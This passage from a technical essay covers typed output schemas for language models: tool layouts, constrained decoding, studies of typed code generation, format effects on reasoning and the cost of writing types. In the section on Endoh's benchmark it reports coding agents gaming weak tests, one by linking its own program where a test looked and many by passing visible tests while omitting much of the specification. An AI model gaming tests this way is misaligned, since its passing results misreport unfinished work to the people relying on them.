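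Small details of presentation also affected the output. Blinn and colleagues printed the definitions in the syntax of the language the model had to write, because this seemed to keep the output in that language. They first replaced omitted function bodies with an ellipsis, but leaving the space blank worked better, because the ellipsis made the models, especially StarCoder2, more likely to write an ellipsis instead of code.

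### Comparing layouts on real requests

For the refund task, these results suggest starting with separate tools, plain names, few arguments and a comment wherever the model has to make a judgement:

```
approve_refund(order: OrderId, damaged_items: list of ItemId)
refuse_refund(order: OrderId, reason: text)
refer_refund(order: OrderId, colleague: Colleague)
    Use when the message and photo don't settle whether
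    the item arrived damaged.
not_a_refund(customer_text: text)
    Use for anything else, including requests for a replacement.
```

The prompt should also define `OrderId`, `ItemId` and `Colleague`, but it doesn't need the rest of the shop's database.

The best layout depends on the model, so a spec's author should compare a few candidates on her own requests. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 requests per layout ranked the layouts much as the full set of 2,748 did. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the same order, and it fell to 0.72 with 36 requests. With simple test instructions generated from the schema, the correlation was only 0.57, because a model can follow a layout on isolated calls but stop following it during a longer task. For example, six of the seven older models usually managed the ask-for-the-arguments variant on isolated calls but completed only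 3% to 29% of the real tasks with it.

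## Making the model keep to the types

A model may return output that doesn't match the declared types. In the refund task, the schema may require the amount to be a number, but the model may still return the text "£40" or start its output with a friendly sentence that the payment software can't read. The author can state the types in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them, check the finished output and send any errors back to the model, or use software that blocks invalid tokens while the model generates.

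| Method | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| State the types in the prompt | Nothing | Some outputs are invalid, and the next program may stop or misinterpret them |
| Check the output and return the errors | Every output that the software accepts is well typed | The model may use up its attempts, or satisfy the check with a different wrong value |
| Block invalid tokens | Every finished output passes the checker | The model may never finish, or may settle for a valid output that is wrong |

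How well prompting alone works depends on the model. When Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick asked six open-weight models for answers in JSON and three other formats in *The Format Tax* (2026), only 55.7% of the outputs followed the format. Tool calls seem to be easier. Verma compared three models in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Without enforcement, two wrote valid calls every time, and the third, Qwen3-8B, did so 84.5% of the time.

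Returning the errors works well for capable models and badly for weak ones. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on 292 TypeScript programs that had failed to compile. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with types, and its compiler rejects badly typed code before it runs. Each model received the faulty program and the compiler's message, and had one attempt to fix it. Qwen2.5 32B failed to produce code that compiled for 36 of the programs, and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B failed for 194. Of Qwen's corrected programs, 88% compiled but only 65.4% passed their tests.

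A check on finished output can apply any rule that ordinary code can test, including "at most what the customer paid". But the error message may lead the model to make the wrong correction. If the model outputs a £400 refund on an £85 order and the error message gives the limit as £85, it may then output £85, which passes the check even though the right refund was £40.

### Blocking one token at a time

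Software that blocks tokens has to judge unfinished output, which an ordinary type checker can't do. A type checker reports an error for `parseInt(num` because the bracket is still open, but a perfectly good program may begin that way. Mündler and colleagues therefore wrote a *completion engine*, which decides whether any continuation would make the text well typed. If $L$ is the set of well-typed programs, the engine accepts the texts in

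$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \exists s' : s\,s' \in L \,\}$$

Here $s$ is the program so far and $s'$ is some way of finishing it. Generation then works as follows:

1. The software samples a next token from the model's probabilities.
2. The engine tests whether the program, with that token added, can still become well typed.
3. If it can, the software keeps the token and goes back to the first step.
4. If it can't, the software sets the token's probability to zero, scales up the others and samples again.
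5. The software accepts the token that ends the output only if the program is complete and well typed.

In one of the paper's examples, a model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. It has reached this point:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` requires text, but `num` is a number. Without the engine, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but leaves `num` as a number, so the program didn't compile. The engine rejects that continuation and allows `.toString()`. It finds this option by searching through the types, where it sees that a number has a member function called `toString` that returns text. With the engine, CodeLlama chose `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

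The engine seldom has to reject a token. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token sampled was acceptable 99.4% of the time, so Mündler and colleagues sample first and check afterwards. When they instead checked every token in the vocabulary at each step, as earlier systems did, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

A simple output schema needs a much simpler engine. Once the model has written `"outcome": "`, the engine only has to block tokens that don't begin or continue one of the permitted outcomes. Model providers offer this blocking as a ready-made feature, but an author who wants to enforce her own rules this way needs access to the model's token probabilities.

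### How blocking distorts the choice

The earlier formula for the effect of a type assumed that the model renormalises, so that valid outputs keep their relative probabilities. Sampling complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones preserves these relative probabilities, but blocking tokens does not. As *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, blocking checks whether a valid completion exists after each token and ignores how likely the model is to write one.

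Suppose an output can begin with token A, which has probability 0.6, or token B, which has probability 0.4. The model completes a valid output with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The chance of a valid output that starts with A is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and for B it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. These add up to 0.42, so A's share of the valid outputs is 0.06/0.42, or 14%. Blocking still chooses A 60% of the time, because the engine rejects a first token only if no valid output begins with it.

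| | One free attempt | Retry until valid | Block tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid output starting with A | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| Valid output starting with B | 36% | 86% | 40% |
| Invalid output | 58% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the distortion follows from the scaling in step 4. Let $Z_i(s)$ be the total probability of the tokens that the engine allows at position $i$ of the output $s$. Blocking generates a valid output with probability

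$$P_{\text{block}}(s) = \frac{P(s)}{\prod_i Z_i(s)}$$

*AdapTrack* (2025) compares two valid outputs this way and shows that their relative probabilities change unless the products are equal. If the second token determines whether the output is valid, the product is 0.1 for outputs that start with A and 0.9 for outputs that start with B. Blocking makes the first group ten times as likely as in a free attempt, and the second group only 1.1 times as likely. Retrying divides both groups' original probabilities by 0.42, so their ratio stays the same.

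The effect can be larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a grammar for strings of five binary digits, in which any string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. Seventeen strings are valid, and the model gives them equal probability. Blocking produces 00000 half the time, when it should appear about 6% of the time (1/17).

Whether the distortion is harmful depends on why the outputs that start with A are invalid. In the refund task, suppose A opens an approval and B opens the escape value `NotARefund`. If a customer wants her money back and the model's approvals are invalid only because it writes "£40" as text, blocking corrects the notation and keeps the approval. Retrying would mostly give `NotARefund`, which is wrong. But for the customer who asked for a new lamp, the model may start an approval that would continue with "one replacement lamp" where the amount belongs, and blocking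 forces it to put a number there instead. Retrying would be better here because it would give `NotARefund` 86% of the time.

To restore the right proportions exactly, the software would need the total probability of all the valid completions of each partial output. This is impractical to compute, so researchers have proposed approximations. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes that such a method's outputs should always satisfy the constraint, get steadily closer to the right proportions as the method runs longer, and already be close after a short time. For short outputs, retrying until an output is valid may be simpler. This takes 1/0.42 = 2.4 attempts on average in the example, but would take a thousand if only one output in a thousand were valid.

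### Two studies of typed code

Mündler and colleagues tested their method on TypeScript versions of two standard sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used six open-weight models with between 2 and 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote programs from a description, the method reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%, because about 94% of the errors were type errors.

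The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. It rose by 5.0% when the models translated programs from Python, and by 37.0% when they repaired programs that hadn't compiled.

Making a program compile helped far more when a strong model had written it. On HumanEval, the method made 59 more of Gemma 2 2B's 636 programs compile, but only about seven more passed, raising the pass rate from 29.1% to 30.2%. For Qwen2.5 32B, 15 more programs compiled and about 14 more passed. This is likely because the strong model usually had the right solution apart from a slip in the types, while the weak model's programs often had other errors too.

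Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same method on the same six models and got the opposite result. They generated about 100,000 programs at three temperatures, with ten runs for each setting. Free generation passed more tests in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. These are the HumanEval results at temperature 0.1:

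| Model | Passed, free | Passed, blocked | Compiled, free | Compiled, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

A method that allows only well-typed programs can still produce fewer that compile, because its guarantee covers only finished programs. Some runs reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens with the program incomplete. For Qwen-2.5-32B, this happened in 3.5% of blocked runs and in none of the free ones.

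Biagiola and colleagues trace the problem to the checker, which rejects some valid programs because the engine covers only part of TypeScript. For example, the engine doesn't support programmer-defined types or calls to functions that appear later in the file. Of 4,231 compilable programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints, the engine would have rejected 982, or 23%.

In one exercise, the model has to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Gemma 2 2B's unconstrained solution calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the engine rejects the call because the helper hasn't been defined yet. It accepts the letters `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` begins with them, and then blocks `Palindrome`. The model therefore writes `isNaN`, which tests whether something is not a number, and later defines an unused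 helper called `isN`, so the program is well typed but wrong. On other runs, the model repeated the same text after `isNaN` until it reached a limit.

This is an extreme form of the distortion in the previous example. The engine accepts `is` because it has a valid completion, even though the model was very unlikely to choose that completion.

### A complete checker, and fine-tuning

To test this diagnosis, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a checker that accepts every valid document. They then made the checker incomplete on purpose, for instance by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, so that the model had to write `foo= 1` instead of `foo = 1`. The table gives the share of 100 tasks in which the output exactly matched the reference, averaged over ten runs:

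| Model | Free | Complete checker | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete checker greatly helped the weakest model and did not harm the strongest, which already made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding a single meaningless space ruined the strongest model's output, and most of its runs timed out. Forbidding comments had no such effect. The damage depends on how often the model would have used the forbidden feature, and models nearly always write that space.

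These results are probably more relevant to output schemas than the TypeScript results are, because a schema is also a small language for which a complete checker is feasible. They suggest that authors should avoid needless restrictions, such as unusual spacing, even when the restricted form can express everything they need.

Instead of extending the checker, researchers can train the model to write programs that the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models with a reward for each program that the TypeScript engine accepted. On HumanEval, Qwen-2.5-32B's score with blocking rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its 82.0% without blocking. Gemma 2 2B's scores with and without blocking became nearly equal, but only because its score without blocking fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. That drop may have occurred because the reward didn't depend on whether a program worked. The training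 exercises also came from the sets used for testing, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. *GrammarRL* likewise trains the model with the constraint switched on, and scores complete outputs.

### Why the two studies disagree

Without blocking, Qwen2.5 32B passed 79.6% of the HumanEval exercises in the study by Mündler and colleagues and about 82% in the one by Biagiola and colleagues. These scores are close, but with blocking the model passed 81.8% in the first study and 72.3% in the second, so the disagreement comes from how the two groups applied the method.

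Because their engine didn't cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without blocking and used blocking only to regenerate those that didn't. A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so under this rule blocking could raise the score but never lower it. Biagiola and colleagues applied blocking to every program. The large majority would have compiled without it, and an incomplete checker can spoil such programs.

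Mündler and colleagues describe their rule as imitating an engine that covers the whole language. That is reasonable, and the TOML results support the idea that a complete checker does little damage. But the rule also gives the blocked method a second attempt at each failed exercise, while free generation gets only one attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt. A fairer comparison would give free generation a second attempt too.

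Both results can be true, and together they suggest generating freely, running the real compiler, and using blocking only for the programs that fail. The case for blocking is weaker where models rarely make type errors, and newer models probably make fewer than the models tested here, which date from 2023 and 2024. Blocking has a stronger case in languages that models know less well. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 40% to 60% of the programs that models wrote in OCaml and Haskell failed to compile, though those models are also old.

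### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

A format can also affect how well the model works out its answer. Researchers disagree about whether this comes from asking for a format in the prompt or from the blocking. This matters in practice because switching off the blocking would not help if the request is the cause.

Lee and colleagues tested this by running the same prompts with and without blocking, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Verma did the same with 200 grade-school mathematics problems and three models. The table shows the share of correct answers:

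| | Free text | Format requested | Requested and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six models | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss in accuracy comes from the request. Blocking raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2% but hardly changed accuracy. Verma concludes that blocking causes the loss, mainly because Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points.

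The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Lee and colleagues report an average across four formats and three subjects. On their mathematics problems in JSON, the closest match to Verma's test, blocking lowered the scores of four of the six models by a further 3.5 to 10.9 points. The effect of blocking evidently varies a lot between models, and Verma's small sample happened to include one whose score drops sharply.

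A careless comparison can also make output format appear to affect scores when it doesn't. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its reasoning mode was on and long reasoning used up the token limit before the answer appeared. Verma noticed the problem because the model normally scores about 92%.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend blocking by proving that it can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the constraint allows that answer and the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Their proof uses the formula above, in which each $Z_i$ is at most 1, so dividing by the product of the $Z_i$ can't lower the probability of a valid output.

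The proof compares blocking with a single unconstrained attempt and counts an invalid answer as wrong. If the correct output in the earlier example starts with B, blocking raises its chance from 36% to 40%, consistent with the proof, but retrying would raise it to 86%. The condition about reasoning also matters, because blocking can change the reasoning itself if the model has to reason inside a JSON field.

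Nguyen and colleagues distinguish constraints on the format from constraints on the answer, such as "a whole number from 0 to 999". In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the answer constraint required exactly four letters. Constraining the answer helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%. Answer constraints are effectively refinement types, and the gain comes from what the person writing them knows about the answer.

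The researchers disagree partly because they score invalid outputs differently. If the answer is right but the JSON is broken, Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong, because software couldn't read it. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from the text, because they want to measure reasoning. An author whose system can't retry should care more about Nguyen and colleagues' kind of score, since she can't use a broken output however good the reasoning was.

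### Reasoning first, fields second

How much a format hurts performance also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve 100 difficult mathematics problems, either with free reasoning or in a detailed JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach and each verified step. Software didn't block any tokens, so the comparison measures only the effect of asking for the schema.

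| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

No model lost more than four points on easy problems. Haiku's large loss came mostly from answers that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan allowed four times as many tokens. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of its loss.

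Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5. Their schemas were much simpler, with little more than one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, and Fan found that the loss grows with the complexity of the schema. Two other fairly recent closed models in Lee and colleagues' tests also did at least as well when asked for a format as without one. Stronger models can still lose accuracy, though. On a set of competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems out of 133.

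Whichever side is right about the cause, the remedy is to let the model reason freely and then have it fill in the typed fields. Lee and colleagues tried this with a second call that only reformats a finished answer. Accuracy was 6.8 points higher on average than when they asked for the format directly, with significant gains in 42 of 72 comparisons and significant losses in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it answered raised accuracy by 9.2 points, but made 11 of the comparisons worse. Fan asked for the reasoning and then the JSON in a single reply, which recovered 80% to 87% of the loss for the two models in the table whose performance had dropped.

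Forcing a tool call stops a model from writing out its reasoning before the call. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, the model wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. A model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad first should do much better. For the refund task, an author whose model has no scratchpad should let it reason about the message in text before it calls `approve_refund` or another tool.

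### Valid calls with wrong values

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) considers a wrong answer in a valid schema more worrying for small models than invalid JSON, which at least causes an error that someone can notice. A tool call that breaks the schema is an *interface misuse*, and one that fits the schema but is wrong or useless for the task is a *semantic misuse*. Blocking prevents interface misuse but has little effect on semantic misuse.

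Verma measured both on a standard test of tool calling:

| Model | Valid calls, free | Valid calls, blocked | Correct calls, free | Correct calls, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

A call counts as correct if it names the right function with the right arguments. Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls, so blocking didn't change them. For Qwen3-8B, blocking made another 15.5% of the calls valid but only another 5.5% correct. Verma suggests that the newly correct calls already had the right content, but in a form that the parser couldn't read. More than 40% of each model's calls were still wrong. The models are small and the test used 40 items per category in each run, so the exact rates won't carry over to a large model.

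The models differed most on requests where no available function was suitable. The correct response was to make no call, which Qwen3-8B did 91.5% of the time, Llama 79.0% and Mistral 46.0%. Mistral's unnecessary calls can be well typed, and a schema check would not stop those that are. Requiring a tool call for every message makes this worse, because the model can then decline only if the tools include an escape value like `not_a_refund`.

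## What the types cost to author

The four refund tools contain seven fields and three named types, and someone who knows the shop could write them down in a few minutes. Most of the work comes before and after that. The cost has four parts:

| Job | Example from the refund task |
|---|---|
| Deciding what needs a type | The reason for a refusal can be plain text, but an order number should have its own type |
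| Choosing the type | A customer may report several broken items, so `damaged_items` has to be a list |
| Writing it | Someone declares `ItemId` and describes each tool in the format that the model's provider requires |
| Keeping it current | The shop starts to offer store credit, and the outcomes need a new form |

The closest measurements come from program code, where programmers add types to variables that lack them.

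### Adding types to unfamiliar code

In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (2018), Ore, Elbaum and colleagues asked 71 programmers to add physical units, the kind of type missing from the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software. They took 20 samples of open-source robotics code, between 4 and 57 lines long, and highlighted one variable in each. The programmer chose the variable's unit from 21 options: 19 common units, "no units" and "other". For example, if the code multiplies a variable by a time in seconds to get a distance in metres, the variable must be in metres per second.

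Without any help, the programmers chose the right unit in 71 of 138 answers, or 51%. A correct answer took 136 seconds on average, and a wrong one took 169. Including the time spent on wrong answers, the programmers took nearly five minutes for each correct type, and they still wouldn't know which of their answers were right.

The difficulty of a question depended mostly on the clues around the variable. All six people who saw one variable correctly identified it as a quaternion, an uncommon way of describing a rotation, probably because its value came from a function with "Quaternion" in its name. Only 2 of the 12 answers about two other variables, which were in plain radians, were right. Programming experience made no significant difference.

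The programmers also explained each answer. Ore and colleagues sorted the explanations by the main clue:

| Explanation | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 36 | 35 |
| Names and the arithmetic in the code | 20 | 5 |
| Comments in the code | 11 | 3 |
| The variable has no unit | 4 | 19 |
| The unit depends on the input | 0 | 5 |

The fourth row concerns the first job, deciding what needs a type. More than a quarter of all errors came from people who thought the variable didn't need a unit, though only two of the 20 variables had none.

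People who relied on names alone were right about half the time, while those who also followed the arithmetic were right in 20 of 25 answers. Following the arithmetic probably helps, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because some samples contained no useful arithmetic and may have been harder for everyone.

### How a suggestion changes the answer

For some questions, Ore and colleagues showed a suggested unit with a warning that it might be wrong. A correct suggestion raised accuracy from 51% to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it to 28%. The incorrect suggestions were chosen at random from the list, so many must have been implausible, yet 30 of the 137 answers (22%) repeated them, which nearly matches the 23-point drop in accuracy.

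The paper says that a correct suggestion multiplied the risk of an error by 0.40 and an incorrect one by 2.66. Those figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the change in risk when errors are this common. The error rate was 49% without a suggestion, 27% with a correct one and 72% with an incorrect one, so the risk changed by factors of about 0.6 and 1.5.

Because the benefit and the harm are about the same size, Ore and colleagues recommend that tools suggest a type only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. They tried an existing tool, Phriky, on the same 20 variables. It suggested units for seven, five of them correctly, so it met this standard but gave no help with the other 13.

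Correct suggestions seemed to help most with the hardest questions, where accuracy rose from 17% to 50%. Some of that gain may not be due to the suggestions, because the researchers classed a question as hard if few people had answered it correctly without help. Most of these questions had only six unaided answers, so some of the low scores were probably bad luck. Accuracy on these questions rose slightly, to 23%, even when the suggestion was wrong.

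*An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, a later study with 97 developers, also used 20 samples of robotics code and again found 51% accuracy and about two minutes per correct answer. A single suggestion again had strong effects, both helpful and harmful, but three suggestions kept the benefit without the harm. Suggestions did not slow people down. Perhaps a list leads people to compare the options with the code instead of accepting the only one they see. The two studies are similar enough that they may share some data, so the second shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation of the 51%.

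An author who wants help from a model could therefore ask for three candidate types instead of one. For the broken items in an order, the model might propose:

```
damaged_items:  ItemId
damaged_items:  list of ItemId
damaged_items:  list of (ItemId, quantity)
```

Seeing these together may remind her that order 4417 was for two identical lamps. If the lamps share a product number, only the third type clearly records whether one or both broke.

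### What carries over to an author's own task

An author who writes the types for her own task should make fewer mistakes of this kind. The programmers in both studies were working on code they had never seen, so they had to infer what somebody else had meant. The person writing the refund specification already knows whether she means pounds or pence.

The participants in the first study may also have been worse at this than professional developers. Ore and colleagues recruited them through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $10 regardless of their score. A quarter had less than a year's experience with languages like C++ and Java, and three quarters had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems. However, they had to pass a screening test, and fewer than a third of those who finished it passed. The recorded times may be too long because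 people could take breaks during the two hours allowed for the whole test, although the researchers capped the most extreme values.

The recruits' two minutes per type is close to what Ore and colleagues calculated from an earlier study, in which three researchers added types to JavaScript programs. Those researchers took 128 seconds per type in one type system and 136 in another.

The experiment was easier than an author's job in one respect, because every question already had an answer for the programmer to find. An author often discovers that she hasn't decided what she wants. Whether a rate limiter should reject a request with a cost of zero, for example, is a policy choice, and she may have to consult everyone whose software calls the limiter. Neither study measured the work of making such decisions. An author will probably spend less time than these programmers on recognising the right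 type and more on deciding what she wants. A full formal specification increases the second kind of work most.

The results apply more directly to someone who inherits a specification. A colleague who has to work out whether a field called `account` can refer to a supplier is in much the same position as the programmers in the experiment.

### Letting a model write the types

Models can now do much of the writing. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models add types to 6,000 pieces of Python code. They checked each attempt with mypy, a program that looks for type errors without running the code. If mypy found any, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times.

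| Model | Code that passed mypy | Types identical to the developers' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.6% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 88.6% | 68.2% |

The first column is a share of code samples and the second is a share of individual types, but they still show that code can pass the checker with types that the developers didn't choose. One reason is that a type can be too broad to conflict with anything. For one function, a model declared the result to be a dictionary from `Any` to `Any`. In Python, `Any` accepts every value, so the declaration doesn't restrict what the dictionary contains.

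Many samples failed the check because of faults in the original code, such as a missing return statement, so a failure doesn't prove that a type is wrong, either.

These models are now old, and newer ones do better. Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026), in *Prompt Less, Infer More*, removed all the types from 12 popular Python projects and tried to restore them. The projects had been almost fully typed, so there were about 13,000 types to recover. Their system, SALT, works as follows:

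1. An ordinary program analysis follows values through the code. If every caller passes text to a function's parameter, for instance, the analysis concludes that the parameter is text.
2. The analysis fills in every type that this evidence settles.
3. For the rest, the system picks the functions that are connected to the most other unresolved functions, and asks the model for their types.
4. The analysis runs again with the new types, which may settle others without another call to the model.

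Oh and colleagues compared SALT with Aider, a general coding assistant, using the same models for both:

| Model | Types to restore | Aider: correct | Aider: cost | SALT: correct | SALT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 12,984 | 84.1% | $285.08 | 85.8% | $61.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,606 | 92.7% | $73.42 | 93.1% | $18.49 |

"Correct" again means identical to the developers' type. With GPT-5.5, SALT got only about six more types right than Aider, so its main advantage is the price, just over one cent per type. The GPT-5.5 test was also easier than the other one because, to save money, the researchers removed types from only a tenth of the files, so the model could still see the types in the rest of each project.

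Each type costs about a cent to write, which is negligible compared with two minutes of a programmer's time. A person still has to spend time finding the 7% of types that differ from what the developers wrote and deciding which of those matter.

### Confirming that a proposed type is the intended one

A model that infers types from existing code can only use evidence of how people have used that code so far. Oh and colleagues examined 169 errors that SALT's program analysis made before any model was involved, and in 121 of them the inferred type was too narrow. For example, in a library for displaying text in a terminal, the parameter `border_style` sets the look of a table's border. The project's own code only ever passes text to it, so the analysis concluded that it must be text. The developers had also meant it to accept a special style object, because programmers outside the project might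 want to pass one.

The models made a different kind of mistake. In one project, a parameter called `cert` held the location of a security certificate, and the code that called the function passed a `Path` object. Aider's model had this code in its prompt but still guessed that the parameter was a string, reasoning that a certificate's file path usually is one. The programmers who judged units by names alone reasoned in a similar way.

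Both mistakes could easily occur in a specification. Suppose the shop gives a model last year's refund decisions and asks it to propose types. Every difficult case went to Maya or Tom, so the model declares:

```
Colleague:  Maya | Tom
```

The type is right if only these two may handle difficult cases, but if they just happened to be the only people in the office, the type will exclude the next person the shop hires. The records are the same either way, so someone at the shop has to say which it is.

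Running a type checker won't settle such questions. When a restored type differed from the developers' own, Oh and colleagues replaced the restored type with `Any` and ran a checker again. In 71% of SALT's mismatches, the number of warnings stayed the same, which means the mismatched type had added none. Some of these types are probably acceptable alternatives, and others are too broad or too narrow, but the checker's warnings don't show which are which.

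Like a programmer who sees a single suggestion, an author who reviews a single proposed type may accept a wrong one that she would never have written herself. Suggestions also affect models. SALT's accuracy was 9.5% higher than Aider's where the hints from its analysis were exactly right, and 3.0% lower where they were wrong. People in the unit experiment lost as much from a bad suggestion as they gained from a good one. However, their suggestions were random, while SALT's hints were based on evidence in the code.

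Besides asking for three candidates, the author could write down the type she expects before she looks at the model's. She could also ask for examples of requests that the type would reject. An example such as "Refer this one to Priya, who started on Monday" shows the problem with the two-name type more plainly than the declaration does. These are reasonable precautions, but none of these studies tested them on specifications.

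### How much longer a model takes to write typed code

A model that writes types as part of a program spends time and tokens on them. Endoh measured this in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (2026) by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a small version of the version-control program Git. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote four commands and then added four more. Endoh repeated this 20 times in each of 13 languages and two typed variants of languages that don't require types.

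One of the variants was Python with full types and mypy's strict setting. It gives the cleanest comparison, because the language is otherwise the same:

| Average per run | Plain Python | Python with strict types | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the first version | 32.9 s | 52.7 s | 1.6 |
| Time for the extension | 41.8 s | 72.6 s | 1.7 |
| Total cost | $0.38 | $0.57 | 1.5 |
| Lines in the final program | 235 | 326 | 1.4 |
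| Exchanges between the model and its tools | 13.1 | 21.4 | 1.6 |

The number of exchanges rose more than the length of the program did, so the extra time probably came from running the checker and fixing the problems it reported, as well as from writing the types.

Other pairs show a similar slowdown. TypeScript took 1.6 times as long as JavaScript, and Ruby with a type checker called Steep took 2.6 times as long as plain Ruby. Comparisons between unrelated languages are much harder to interpret. Perl, Lua and Scheme don't require types, yet all three took longer than Go, Java and Rust, which do. Endoh, a Ruby developer who warns readers of that bias, suggests that the amount of training data for each language also matters.

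Every run in both versions of Python passed its tests, so the benchmark found a cost for types and no benefit. But its tests were too weak to reveal a benefit. One of them looked for the finished program in a folder where it didn't exist, which is why two of the Rust runs failed. The first Go agent got around this by putting a link to its own program there, so from then on that test ran the Go program whatever language the current agent was using. Another test reported success whether or not the value it was meant to check was correct. The agents could also read the tests, and many wrote programs that passed them all while leaving out large parts of the specification.

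These faults distort the measured times less than the pass rates. Still, an agent could stop as soon as the tests passed, so the times measure how long it took to satisfy a weak set of tests. Types might add a different amount of time to writing a program that actually meets its specification, or even save time if the checker finds mistakes early.

On larger tasks, neither typed nor untyped languages had a consistent advantage. In August 2026, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a complete decoder for the compression format zstd from its published specification, without seeing the tests. At a medium effort setting, the better-known untyped languages were cheaper and more accurate as a group. At the highest setting, the results were mixed, and a couple of typed languages did best. The agents also wrote a version of the document converter Pandoc, with some tests visible and others hidden. On that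 task, whether a language was typed had no strong relation to its cost or its score on the hidden tests.

Popular languages tended to do better than obscure ones in both tasks, which again suggests that training data affects performance. But two tasks are too few to support a general conclusion, and their set-up had more than 100 faults that needed fixing before the final runs.

### Where the extra tokens go

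Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, looked more closely at what agents do with the extra tokens. ("Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible.) Five models solved 100 competition problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, with all the tests visible. Of these languages, only Python lets a programmer run code without passing a type check. The table shows how many tokens each model wrote for the same problem, compared with Python:

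| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

All the differences are statistically significant except Gemma's for Java and Rust. Accuracy was similar in all four languages, except that Gemma's was much lower in OCaml.

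Program length explains little of this. For the three open models, the median solution was 272 tokens in OCaml and 190 in Python, but the agents wrote a median of 6,706 tokens to produce it in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. For Gemma and Qwen, much of the difference came from correcting errors. On one problem, Gemma had the right algorithm from the start but couldn't get it to compile. It made no progress for 14 rounds, several of which repeated earlier attempts exactly, until it found the mistake in its OCaml. The same algorithm then passed every test.

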